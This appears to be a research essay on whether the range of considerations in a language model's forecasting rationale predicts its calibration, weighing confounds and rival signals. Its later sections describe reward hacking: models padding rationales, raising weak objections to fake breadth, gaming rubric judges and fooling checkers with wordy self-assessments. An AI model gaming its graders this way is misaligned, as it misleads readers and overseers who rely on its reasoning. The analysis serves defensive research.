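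There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning carries information even when it is not fully faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanations helped another model predict how it would answer altered versions of the same question. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered its answer in 3.3% of reasoning steps on ordinary questions but only 1.5% on questions where its activations indicated high confidence throughout, so its written reconsiderations were at least partly related to its internal confidence.

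A wider range of considerations could predict worse calibration, contrary to the hypothesis. If a model lists more objections when it is internally uncertain but still forecasts 80%, the objections are a reason to trust that forecast less. Whether breadth is a good or bad sign then depends on how much of the uncertainty the forecast already reflects.

In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues include a judge's score for how well the prediction follows from the reasoning. Such a score measures coherence and can't show whether the reasoning produced the prediction, because a rationale written to fit a number chosen in advance can be perfectly coherent. The link between reasoning and prediction is stronger in systems like Cao and colleagues', which calculate the final probability from listed factors. Even there, a model could set the size of each factor to reach a number chosen in advance.

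Training can also change what a model writes. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) compared a model's reasoning before and after training on real outcomes. The reasoning's score for using an explicit forecasting model rose from 0.25 to 0.96, and it mentioned base rates more often. A feature that separates good rationales from bad ones before such training may appear in nearly all rationales afterwards. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes more extreme cases, in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately.

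Training can also strengthen the link between the written considerations and the forecast. Finlay and colleagues' method of training confidence after reasoning encourages a model to use what it has just written. A correlation between breadth and calibration in one version of a model may therefore be stronger, weaker or absent in the next, so anyone relying on it would have to measure it again.

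## Whether breadth would work as a cheap reliability signal

Suppose someone receives a model's forecast that a central bank has a 90% chance of cutting its interest rate, along with the model's reasoning but no record of its earlier forecasts. They must decide whether to plan for 90% or something lower. Counting the considerations in the reasoning would take a few minutes, or cost about a cent if another model did it. But the count is useful only if they can tell from it how far to adjust the 90%.

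### A test of calibration alone

A regression can measure this directly:

logit P(event) = a + (b + cB) × logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability, P(event) is how often such events happen, and B is the breadth of the reasoning, in standard deviations above or below the average. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1, so its logit is ln 9, or about 2.2. A 50% chance has a logit of 0.

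For perfectly calibrated forecasts, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. If b is below 1, the model is overconfident at average breadth, and if a is below 0, it tends to give "yes" too high a probability. The hypothesis is about c. Suppose a = 0, b = 0.6 and c = 0.2. When the reasoning has average breadth, events given a 90% probability happen about 79% of the time. At B = +1, the multiplier rises to 0.8 and they happen about 85% of the time. At B = −1, it falls to 0.4 and they happen about 71% of the time.

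This test separates calibration from accuracy. If broad forecasts have worse Brier scores only because their questions are harder to predict, c is zero. But a positive c is a good sign only when the model is overconfident. If b were 1.2, the model would be underconfident, and a positive c would mean that its broad forecasts were the most underconfident.

If half of the example's 90% forecasts have B = +1 and half have B = −1, the events happen 78% of the time overall. Replacing every 90% with 78% improves the average Brier score by 0.014. Using 85% or 71% instead, depending on breadth, improves it by another 0.005. So nearly three quarters of the benefit comes from correcting the model's overall overconfidence, which doesn't require reading its reasoning.

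Estimating b and c takes hundreds of resolved forecasts, so the method still needs a track record, though someone other than the reader can collect it. That is realistic for a widely used model, because a researcher can ask it about thousands of events that resolved after its training data ended. But the same researcher could then publish b, and the reader could use it to correct the 90% without counting considerations.

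### What has to be held constant

Length, question difficulty, the extremity of the forecast and the choice of model could each make c look positive when breadth has no effect. Adding length as a separate term would not solve the problem, because that would only move forecasts towards "yes" or "no". It has to multiply logit(p), as breadth does. With length L and difficulty D, the regression becomes:

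logit P(event) = a + (b + cB + dL + eD) × logit(p)

Length needs this treatment because it can be a strong signal by itself. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a benchmark on which one model's output length separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (0.965, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In *U-Space* (2026), by contrast, the lengths of correct and incorrect answers overlapped so much that length was useful on average but not for judging a single answer. The study also lengthened reasoning traces while keeping the answer fixed and adding no information that should change the model's certainty. Uncertainty scores still changed, some of them in opposite directions. A breadth score should be tested the same way, and padding the trace should not change it.

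Some features of the text help distinguish correct from incorrect traces even when length is held constant. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared traces of similar length and found more repeated calculation and self-contradiction in the incorrect ones. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length, model and question on two sets of tasks. Wrong answers came with more hedging on one set, but the estimate for the other was too uncertain to tell. Vocabulary variety, a crude proxy for breadth, was slightly lower in correct traces on one set and higher on the other.

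Whether the model kept or dropped each consideration may also matter. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the share of reasoning steps in failed branches predicted correctness better than length did, across ten models and different levels of difficulty. A coder should therefore probably count dropped considerations separately from those the model kept.

Difficulty is harder to control for. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, studied seven AI advisors on an investment research platform, all built on Google's Gemini models, which predicted price changes over about three months. Across 928 outcomes, the average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the advisors disagreed least and 21.1 in the quarter where they disagreed most. Always predicting no change in price gave nearly the same errors in those two groups, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The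 advisors agreed most about assets that were easier to forecast, and their agreement didn't show that their predictions added anything.

These forecasts were amounts, not probabilities, and most were so small that they could hardly differ from a forecast of no change. A study of breadth could still use this check by replacing the model's probability for each question with a market price, keeping the model's breadth score, and running the same regression. If the score predicted the market's calibration just as well, it would be measuring something about the question.

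The extremity of the forecast can mislead in another way. Suppose a model is calibrated when it says 60%, but its 95% forecasts come true only 80% of the time. If it reasons broadly before most of its 60% forecasts and narrowly before most of its 95% ones, the regression will make breadth look like the reason for the better calibration. Comparing only forecasts of about 95% avoids this. Whoever scores the breadth also shouldn't see the stated probability.

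Finally, each model needs its own a and b, so that c compares forecasts by the same model, and it may need its own c too. In Althoubi's tests, a higher probability assigned by an 8-billion-parameter model to the words of its answer predicted correctness when the model answered without extended reasoning, but predicted error when it reasoned first. If breadth behaved like that, using a value of c from another model, or even from another setting of the same model, could move the 90% in the wrong direction.

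### What a weak correlation is worth

No one has estimated c, so the closest figures are correlations between features of human rationales and accuracy. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found that the Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs) had a correlation with accuracy of .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters. Someone with many forecasts could use such a score to discard the worst ones.

If the score and accuracy are both normally distributed with correlation r, discarding the lowest third of forecasts by score raises average accuracy by 0.545 × r standard deviations, because the top two thirds of a normal distribution have a mean 0.545 standard deviations above the overall mean. The chance that the higher-scoring of two forecasts is also the more accurate one is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

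| Correlation with accuracy | Gain from dropping the lowest third | Chance that the higher score marks the better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | 0.03 standard deviations | 52% |
| .19 | 0.10 | 56% |
| .51 | 0.28 | 67% |

Real accuracy scores are skewed, so these figures are approximations. Dropping weak forecasts may help somewhat more than the table suggests, since the EQM signal is strongest at the bottom of the scale.

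A gain of a tenth of a standard deviation is worth having for an organisation that screens thousands of forecasts at almost no cost. It is much less useful to a reader with one forecast. Picking the better of two forecasts 56% of the time is only slightly better than chance, and this reader has no second forecast to compare.

### Text against other signs of skill

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues also compared EQMs with other information that a reader might have about a human forecaster. They fitted the composite on one season of the Good Judgment Project's tournament and applied it to the next, for 990 forecasters over three pairs of seasons. These are the average correlations with accuracy:

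| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| EQM composite | .16 | .55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Making smaller updates | .13 | .57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Older text measures | .05 | .43 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best guide for choosing whom to trust over a whole season. For a single forecast, the EQM score did slightly better than past accuracy, and it requires only one rationale. This is the most encouraging result for readers who have no track record to consult, but it is less encouraging for breadth, because the patterns closest to breadth contributed almost nothing to the score.

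To improve a crowd's forecasts, the researchers then took the first thirty on each question, kept the ten or twenty that scored best on an indicator, and compared their mean or median with that of all thirty. The clearest improvements came from ranking people, either by past accuracy or by an EQM score averaged over their rationales. Ranking the forecasts by their own EQM scores helped little, especially with the median. The score is best at finding wild forecasts, and a few of those already have little influence on a median.

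People who read the rationales may not predict accuracy any better. Experienced forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 rationales from the tournament, and their average ratings correlated at only .07 with the accuracy of the forecasts, against .23 for the EQM score. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the raters saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of inaccuracy in the data, but it barely affected the ratings. In the later experiment with 24 questions, human ratings did slightly better than EQMs on single forecasts (.19 against .16).

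The signal would be cheap to compute. Scoring a rationale on all sixty patterns cost about $0.007 with GPT-4o, and Karvetski, Huang and colleagues estimate that it would cost $0.018 with Claude Opus 4.7. A model's reasoning trace can be far longer than a human rationale, but an extra 20,000 input tokens would add only $0.05 at the Opus price they quote, $2.50 per million.

### Rival signals from the model

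A language model offers signals that a human forecaster can't. A reader can run it again on the same question, and a developer can look inside it. The rivals to breadth have different requirements:

| Signal | Several runs of the model | Access to its internal activations | Resolved questions to fit the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Stated confidence | No | No | No |
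| Disagreement across repeated forecasts | Yes | No | Only to turn it into a probability |
| Diversity across reasoning chains | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probe on internal activations | No | Yes | Yes |

**Stated confidence** is the easiest signal to get. For a yes-or-no question, it can mean the forecast itself or a separate score for how sure the model is of that forecast. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested the separate score on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The score was a poor guide to accuracy, since lower-confidence forecasts didn't generally have worse Brier scores.

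The forecast itself was more useful after a simple correction fitted to earlier questions, which reduced the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities and the observed frequencies from 10.4 percentage points to 3.4. But corrections don't always transfer. On questions from Kalshi, a different platform, the same kind of correction raised Qwen3-32B's gap from 9.7 points to 14.8.

Some models' stated confidence also needs very little correction. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* describes a reasoning model whose confidence was nearly perfectly calibrated above 60%. A model built from the same base but without extended reasoning put more than 80% of its trivia answers in the top two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%, while the reasoning model spread its answers over more of the scale.

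Disagreement across repeated forecasts did better than the separate confidence score in Dai and colleagues' tests. Forecasts that varied more from run to run tended to have worse Brier scores, although the relationship weakened among the most uncertain forecasts. A forecast of 90% is more trustworthy if five runs give 88%, 91%, 90%, 89% and 92% than if they range from 55% to 97%.

One weakness of agreement, however, is that it depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature of their 8-billion-parameter forecaster, the share of runs giving its most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed. A reader therefore can't compare levels of agreement measured at different temperatures.

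Reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with and without extended reasoning on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model used extended reasoning. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Agreement among runs is weaker evidence of correctness when wrong runs also agree. But the models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so majority voting still captured about the same share of the possible improvement on those mathematics problems. It is unclear whether forecasts of real events behave this way.

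**Diversity across reasoning chains** is the rival signal that sounds most like breadth, but more of it is treated as a sign of lower reliability. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Confidence via Topological and Dirichlet Risk Analysis* (2025) had models answer each question five times, turned each reasoning chain into an embedding, and gave a lower confidence score when the embeddings were further apart. The method, which also used the models' token probabilities, was better calibrated than three alternatives on tests that included stock prediction. Its average calibration gap was still about 26 percentage points, so the result isn't strong support for using this kind of diversity as a signal.

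The two ideas are compatible because one concerns variety within a run and the other concerns variety between runs. Suppose five runs on the central bank question all discuss inflation, wages, past meetings and futures prices. Each run is broad, but the runs resemble one another. If each run instead discusses a single, different consideration, each is narrow and the runs vary widely. Pooling all five texts and counting the considerations would hide this difference, so breadth should be measured within each run and consistency between runs.

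Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether their forecaster's answer would be correct. On the main test set, the probe's average calibration gap was 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.093 for the forecaster's stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. Probes also reduced the gap for two models with no special training in forecasting, from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

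The forecaster's probe separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did (0.756 against 0.758). Its only advantage was better calibration, but it had been trained on resolved questions, while the stated confidence was left uncorrected. A simple correction to the stated numbers might have closed much of the gap. In the same paper's test on mathematics problems, corrected stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe for one of the two models (0.125 against 0.143). For the GLM models, the probes also separated right from wrong better on the full test sets, so a correction to stated confidence probably wouldn't have matched them.

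### Whether breadth would add anything

To test whether breadth adds information beyond these signals, a researcher could include each signal in the regression, multiplied by logit(p), and check whether c stays above zero. Breadth could easily predict calibration on its own but add nothing once the reader knows how much repeated forecasts disagree.

The nearest existing test is discouraging. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to correct other models' forecasts using the question and the original probability. One version also read the rationale. It did not do better, though it should have if the range of considerations carried much extra information about reliability.

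| Original forecaster | What the corrector read | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Question and forecast | 0.126 | 3.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Question, forecast and rationale | 0.125 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Question and forecast | 0.136 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Question, forecast and rationale | 0.137 | 5.2 |

The rationale made almost no difference to accuracy, and calibration got slightly worse for one forecaster and slightly better for the other. This counts against any large effect of breadth, but the corrector had only a billion parameters and was trained on fewer than 8,000 questions. It may not have been able to distinguish five different considerations from one repeated five times. Giving it the merged count as a number would be a fairer test and easy to run.

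In a second discouraging result, Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe reading the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.76. The probe they chose from late in the trace did no better. In that small forecaster, most of the detectable information about whether an answer would be right was present before the model wrote its first consideration.

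Breadth would be most useful when other reliability signals aren't available, such as when a reader has only a forwarded text and doesn't know which model wrote it. Even then, the omissions that distinguished weak human rationales, such as ignoring past cases or the other side, are probably a better guide than the total number of considerations. But no one has measured how much a reader should lower a stated confidence of 90% because of these omissions, and developers could train models to avoid them.

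## Whether the signal would survive being rewarded

A developer who learns that readers trust reasoning with many considerations can make a model look more reliable by training it to list more of them. A human analyst may be tempted to do the same if a manager grades reports on how many considerations they cover. In both cases, the text could cover more considerations while the forecasts stayed the same, which would mislead anyone who relied on the number of considerations.

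### Ways to fake breadth

The rationale for an 80% chance of a rate cut gives three reasons for a cut (falling inflation, past meetings and futures prices) and one against (rising wages). A writer could pad it with a short history of the central bank, or repeat the point about inflation by adding that shoppers are seeing smaller price rises and that the cost of living is steadying. The writer could also raise weak objections and dismiss them at once: "Some worry about the holiday season, but that is unlikely to matter." Two such objections would raise the count from four to six and the balance score from 0.5 to a perfect 1. Or the writer could fill the text with doubts and still forecast 97%.

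The table gives the likely effect of each trick, judging by how the measures work. These are predictions and not test results.

| Trick | Would probably fool | Should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Word count, human ratings | Merged count, effective number |
| Paraphrased duplicates | Word count, software that matches words, embedding scores to some extent | Merged count by a careful coder |
| Objections raised to be dismissed | Merged count, balance, AutoIC, *Dialectical Reasoning* | Effective number, if the weights reflect real influence on the forecast |
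| Cautious prose beside an extreme number | Any measure of the text alone | Measures that compare the text with the number |

Paraphrasing a point raises an embedding-based score, but by less than adding a new point would. If an embedding model gives two versions of one point a similarity of 0.8, the Vendi score is about 1.4, while a careful coder would count 1. A long list of paraphrases could still produce a high score.

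Weak objections are probably the hardest trick to catch, because a coder has to know the subject to recognize them as weak. *Dialectical Reasoning* gives credit for merely mentioning one. Cautious prose beside an extreme forecast should be easier to catch. The EQMs of Karvetski, Huang and colleagues include *Forecast and Rationale Misalign*, which covers a rationale that expresses more or less uncertainty than the forecast does.

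### When the Good Judgment Project graded reasoning

The closest human test was in the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well they followed the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines rather than on accuracy, an approach called process accountability. Half of their score came from other trained forecasters, who rated their explanations without seeing the probabilities. The other half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources.

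Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimate that process accountability added about 21 words to each rationale. It raised accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team. Even the 0.04 may be generous, because the estimate pools four years of data and only the last year had this rule. These are the trained forecasters from that year:

| Judged on | Words, working alone | Accuracy, working alone | Words, in teams | Accuracy, in teams |
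|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.9 | 0.01 | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy and guidelines | 57.5 | 0.09 | 68.4 | 0.22 |
| Guidelines | 61.9 | 0.00 | 73.2 | 0.18 |

Forecasters judged only on the guidelines wrote the most and were no more accurate than those judged on accuracy. The groups had between 82 and 208 members, so some of the small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

Their rationales also became more complex, mainly because they became longer. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimate that each extra word is associated with 0.006 more points of dialectical complexity. Process accountability adds about 0.14 points in total, of which only 0.02 is unrelated to length. Teamwork adds about 0.13, most of it unrelated to length. Teamwork improved accuracy more than four times as much as process accountability did, but the complexity scores alone would not show this difference.

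Readers changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of the explanations by forecasters judged on the guidelines, and 8.2% of those by forecasters judged on accuracy. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever way the writer was judged. But when the project averaged each group's forecasts, the group judged on the guidelines did worse, with a Brier score of 0.33 against 0.28 for the group judged on accuracy, on the scale from 0 to 2.

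Forecasters who reported using more of the guidelines were still more accurate, and the relationship was about as strong under process accountability as under the other rules. So it might be reasonable to compare two forecasters whom an organisation rewards in the same way, but the comparison misleads when only one of them gets credit for the text.

Faking may not explain the result either. People who get no credit for accuracy may put less effort into it, and those judged on both accuracy and the guidelines did well. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, also note that researchers have found conditions under which accountability improves the calibration of probability estimates. The tournament comparisons measured accuracy, so they can't show whether calibration changed.

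### What readers reward

Ratings of the project's rationales suggest that a writer trying to please readers would learn to write longer rationales. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found that length correlated at .62 with the ratings but at −.03 with the accuracy of the forecasts. When they used length and fifty EQM patterns together to predict the ratings, length had the largest weight, but it had a small negative weight when they predicted accuracy the same way. The two sets of weights correlated at only .06.

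The ratings were also much easier to predict than accuracy was. A combination of patterns and length correlated at .74 with the ratings, while the EQM composite correlated at .23 with accuracy. A model trained on such ratings would therefore learn more about what readers like, most clearly longer writing, than about what makes forecasts accurate.

In the later experiment with 24 questions, readers did slightly better than EQMs on single forecasts, perhaps because they were asked how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts. Their ratings still correlated most strongly with length, at .53. Readers can evidently recognise some good reasoning and still overvalue length. Training a model on their ratings could easily lengthen its rationales more than it improves them, since adding words is easier than finding better evidence.

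### How much faking the signal can absorb

The EQM composite's correlation of .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts gives a rough idea of what breadth might lose. Suppose a score is the sum of an honest part, which correlates with accuracy at r = .19, and a faked part, which is unrelated to both accuracy and the honest part. If the variance of the faked part is k times that of the honest part, the correlation becomes

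r ÷ √(1 + k)

The faked part adds to the score's variance but not to its covariance with accuracy. If its variance equals that of the rest of the score, the correlation falls from .19 to about .13. If its variance is three times as large, the correlation halves to about .10. Detecting a correlation of .19 with 80% probability takes about 215 forecasts, and detecting .13 takes about 430, twice as many.

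The result also depends on which forecasters fake more. If weaker forecasters do, the faked part of the score could correlate with accuracy at −.19. If the faked and genuine parts had equal variances, they would then cancel, and the score would not predict accuracy.

If every answer gains the same amount of fake breadth, the correlation stays at .19, so a researcher who checks only the correlation will miss that corrections based on earlier data are now wrong. For example, an overconfident model's 90% forecasts might come true 79% of the time after reasoning of average breadth and 85% of the time after reasoning one standard deviation broader. If its developer then trains it to add one standard deviation of fake breadth to every answer, a reader using the old figures will treat a typical 90% forecast as 85%, when it should still be 79%.

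### Rewarding a model's text

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the higher-rewarded ones more likely. For open-ended writing, the scorer is often another model, such as a reward model that predicts what people would prefer or a judge that checks the answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward but worsens what the reward was meant to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes models that learn to meet the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers falls.

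A reward for breadth would be easy to exploit because it would give points for what an answer includes and deduct none for its faults. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of a rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a particular medical fact. Training raised the share of these criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The judge that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%.

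*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a close parallel in medical advice. A model trained to earn points for each item on a checklist covered more of the list, but its answers became less appropriate, judged by doctors' criteria that were not used in training. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The paper attributes the decline to adding up points, which lets a model make up for missing the one decision that matters by giving advice nobody asked for. Giving credit for related criteria only when an answer met all of them recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length wasn't the main problem.

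A count of considerations adds up points in the same way. The Claude agent that misjudged the Brazilian recycling bill listed seven considerations and omitted the climate summit. Under a breadth reward, it could have raised its score by adding three more points about parliamentary procedure.

Deliberate gaming, in which the model writes for the grader, differs from drift. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes an earlier report of models that fooled the models checking them by writing wordy evaluations of their own answers. The equivalent in forecasting would be a model that ends its trace by announcing that it has weighed seven independent factors on both sides.

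Drift can happen without such a strategy, because training will strengthen any style the scorer slightly prefers, even if nobody meant to reward it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgments and found the largest gaps in preference, of more than 50%, for vague answers and those full of jargon. The reward models favoured both more than people did. Such a scorer might reward a sentence like "many economic and political factors could affect the decision", which sounds broad but names no specific consideration.

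Drift can also make text narrower. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, but that state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them. A forecaster trained with one of these might leave out real considerations to keep its answers short. Its breadth score would then fall even though its forecasts were as reliable as before.

### Rewarding the probability instead

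A developer can avoid grading the text by rewarding only the final number. The Brier score works as a reward if its sign is reversed. When a model believes an event has probability q and states p, its expected reward is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression is 2(q − p), which is zero when p = q, so the model does best by stating its actual probability estimate. The formula doesn't depend on the text, so listing more considerations helps only if it leads to a better probability.

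Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about past news events, using five rewards with this property. They tested each version on 965 other questions.

| Reward | Average calibration gap | Brier score | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0 points | 0.186 | 663 tokens |
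| Logarithmic | 4.3 | 0.165 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 4.5 | 0.168 | 790 |
| Spherical | 5.4 | 0.168 | 363 |
| Brier | 5.7 | 0.165 | 1,089 |
| Beta(8,8) | 9.5 | 0.173 | 2,692 |

The rewards penalize different errors most heavily. Beta(2,8), for example, puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. All five versions were better calibrated than the original. The best-calibrated version wrote about a third less than the original, and the version that wrote the most was the worst calibrated of the five.

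Calibration can therefore improve a great deal without longer reasoning. But Turtel and colleagues didn't measure the range of considerations, and shorter reasoning can contain more of them. They also used one base model and, for the main comparison, trained it once with each reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Rewarding the model's stated probability removes the incentive to fake breadth, but the relationship between breadth and calibration may still change. Average output varied sevenfold between rewards that all favour honest probabilities. A breadth score fitted to the original model could easily be wrong for all the models trained with these rewards.

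A developer might want to reward both breadth and calibration, perhaps because users like thorough explanations. If the bonus for breadth depends only on the reasoning text, the model still scores best by stating its actual probability estimate, at least in theory. But it would broaden its reasoning as far as the bonus made worthwhile, so breadth would lose much of its value as a signal of calibration. The extra considerations might also change the estimate, for better or worse.

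If the judge also sees the forecast, as GPT-4o did when it scored EQMs, its score can reward the model for reporting something other than its belief. Suppose the judge penalizes extreme confidence by deducting λ times the distance between the forecast and 50%. For a belief q well above 50%, the slope of the expected reward at forecast p becomes 2(q − p) − λ, so the best forecast is q − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a model with a belief of 90% maximizes its expected reward by forecasting 85%. This penalty would help an overconfident model but make a calibrated one underconfident.

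### Inflated evidence

People other than the developer can also make a model's reasoning look broader than it should. If someone publishes several misleading articles, a forecasting model that searches the news will have more to write about, and a coder may count each article as a new consideration. Checking the model's text against its sources would not reveal the problem, because the model would be reporting them correctly.

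*The Corroboration Illusion* tested small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that misleading articles worsened the main forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37. The models gave an article the same weight regardless of the publisher named, and they seemed to treat any text on the topic as strong evidence.

Genuine news had a similar but milder effect. Average forecasts rose from 20% when the models used no articles to 46% when they used three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. For one forecaster, adding genuine articles worsened the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. Larger models may handle evidence better, but these results are a reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of reliability.

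Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median improved that forecaster's score on genuine news from 0.250 to 0.222. It also reduced the effect of misleading articles but didn't eliminate it. The paper also recommends looking for corroboration from sources with independent origins and widening the uncertainty when sources disagree. A breadth measure could likewise count independent origins instead of articles, though tracing origins would take much more work than counting articles.

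### Defences

The simplest defence is to keep the breadth measure out of the reward. But a developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the broadest reasoning has still rewarded breadth. Ordinary training on human preferences can also reward length, so the measure could drift even if breadth is never explicitly scored.

If developers reward the text, they can make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. It also checks for reward hacking every 20 steps by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to new questions. The model may be gaming the training judge if a growing share of criteria is accepted by that judge alone. For breadth, the equivalent would be a growing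 share of considerations that a weaker coder counts but a better one rejects as duplicates or padding. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and neither judge's grades show whether the event will happen.

A more demanding check is to remove a consideration and see whether the forecast changes. Removing padding or weak objections should make no difference, so they would get no weight in an effective number of considerations based on the size of each change. Inflating that number by letting irrelevant points change the forecast would usually make the forecast worse, which would reduce the model's reward if it is rewarded for accuracy.

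The check needs many runs, however. If a model's forecasts vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, detecting a five-point shift with 80% probability takes about 28 runs with the consideration and 28 without it. A rationale with five considerations would need about 170 runs, which is a lot of computation to check a single forecast. The check is more practical for a developer auditing a sample of forecasts. It can also miss overlapping evidence, because removing one of two reports of the same speech may not change the forecast even if the speech influenced it. The auditor would have to remove both reports together.

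Whatever the reward, someone should test the signal again on resolved questions after each round of training. The test should measure the average breadth score as well as how breadth relates to calibration, since faking breadth equally on every question changes only the average. If breadth has risen but 90% forecasts come true no more often than before, the old correction is out of date.
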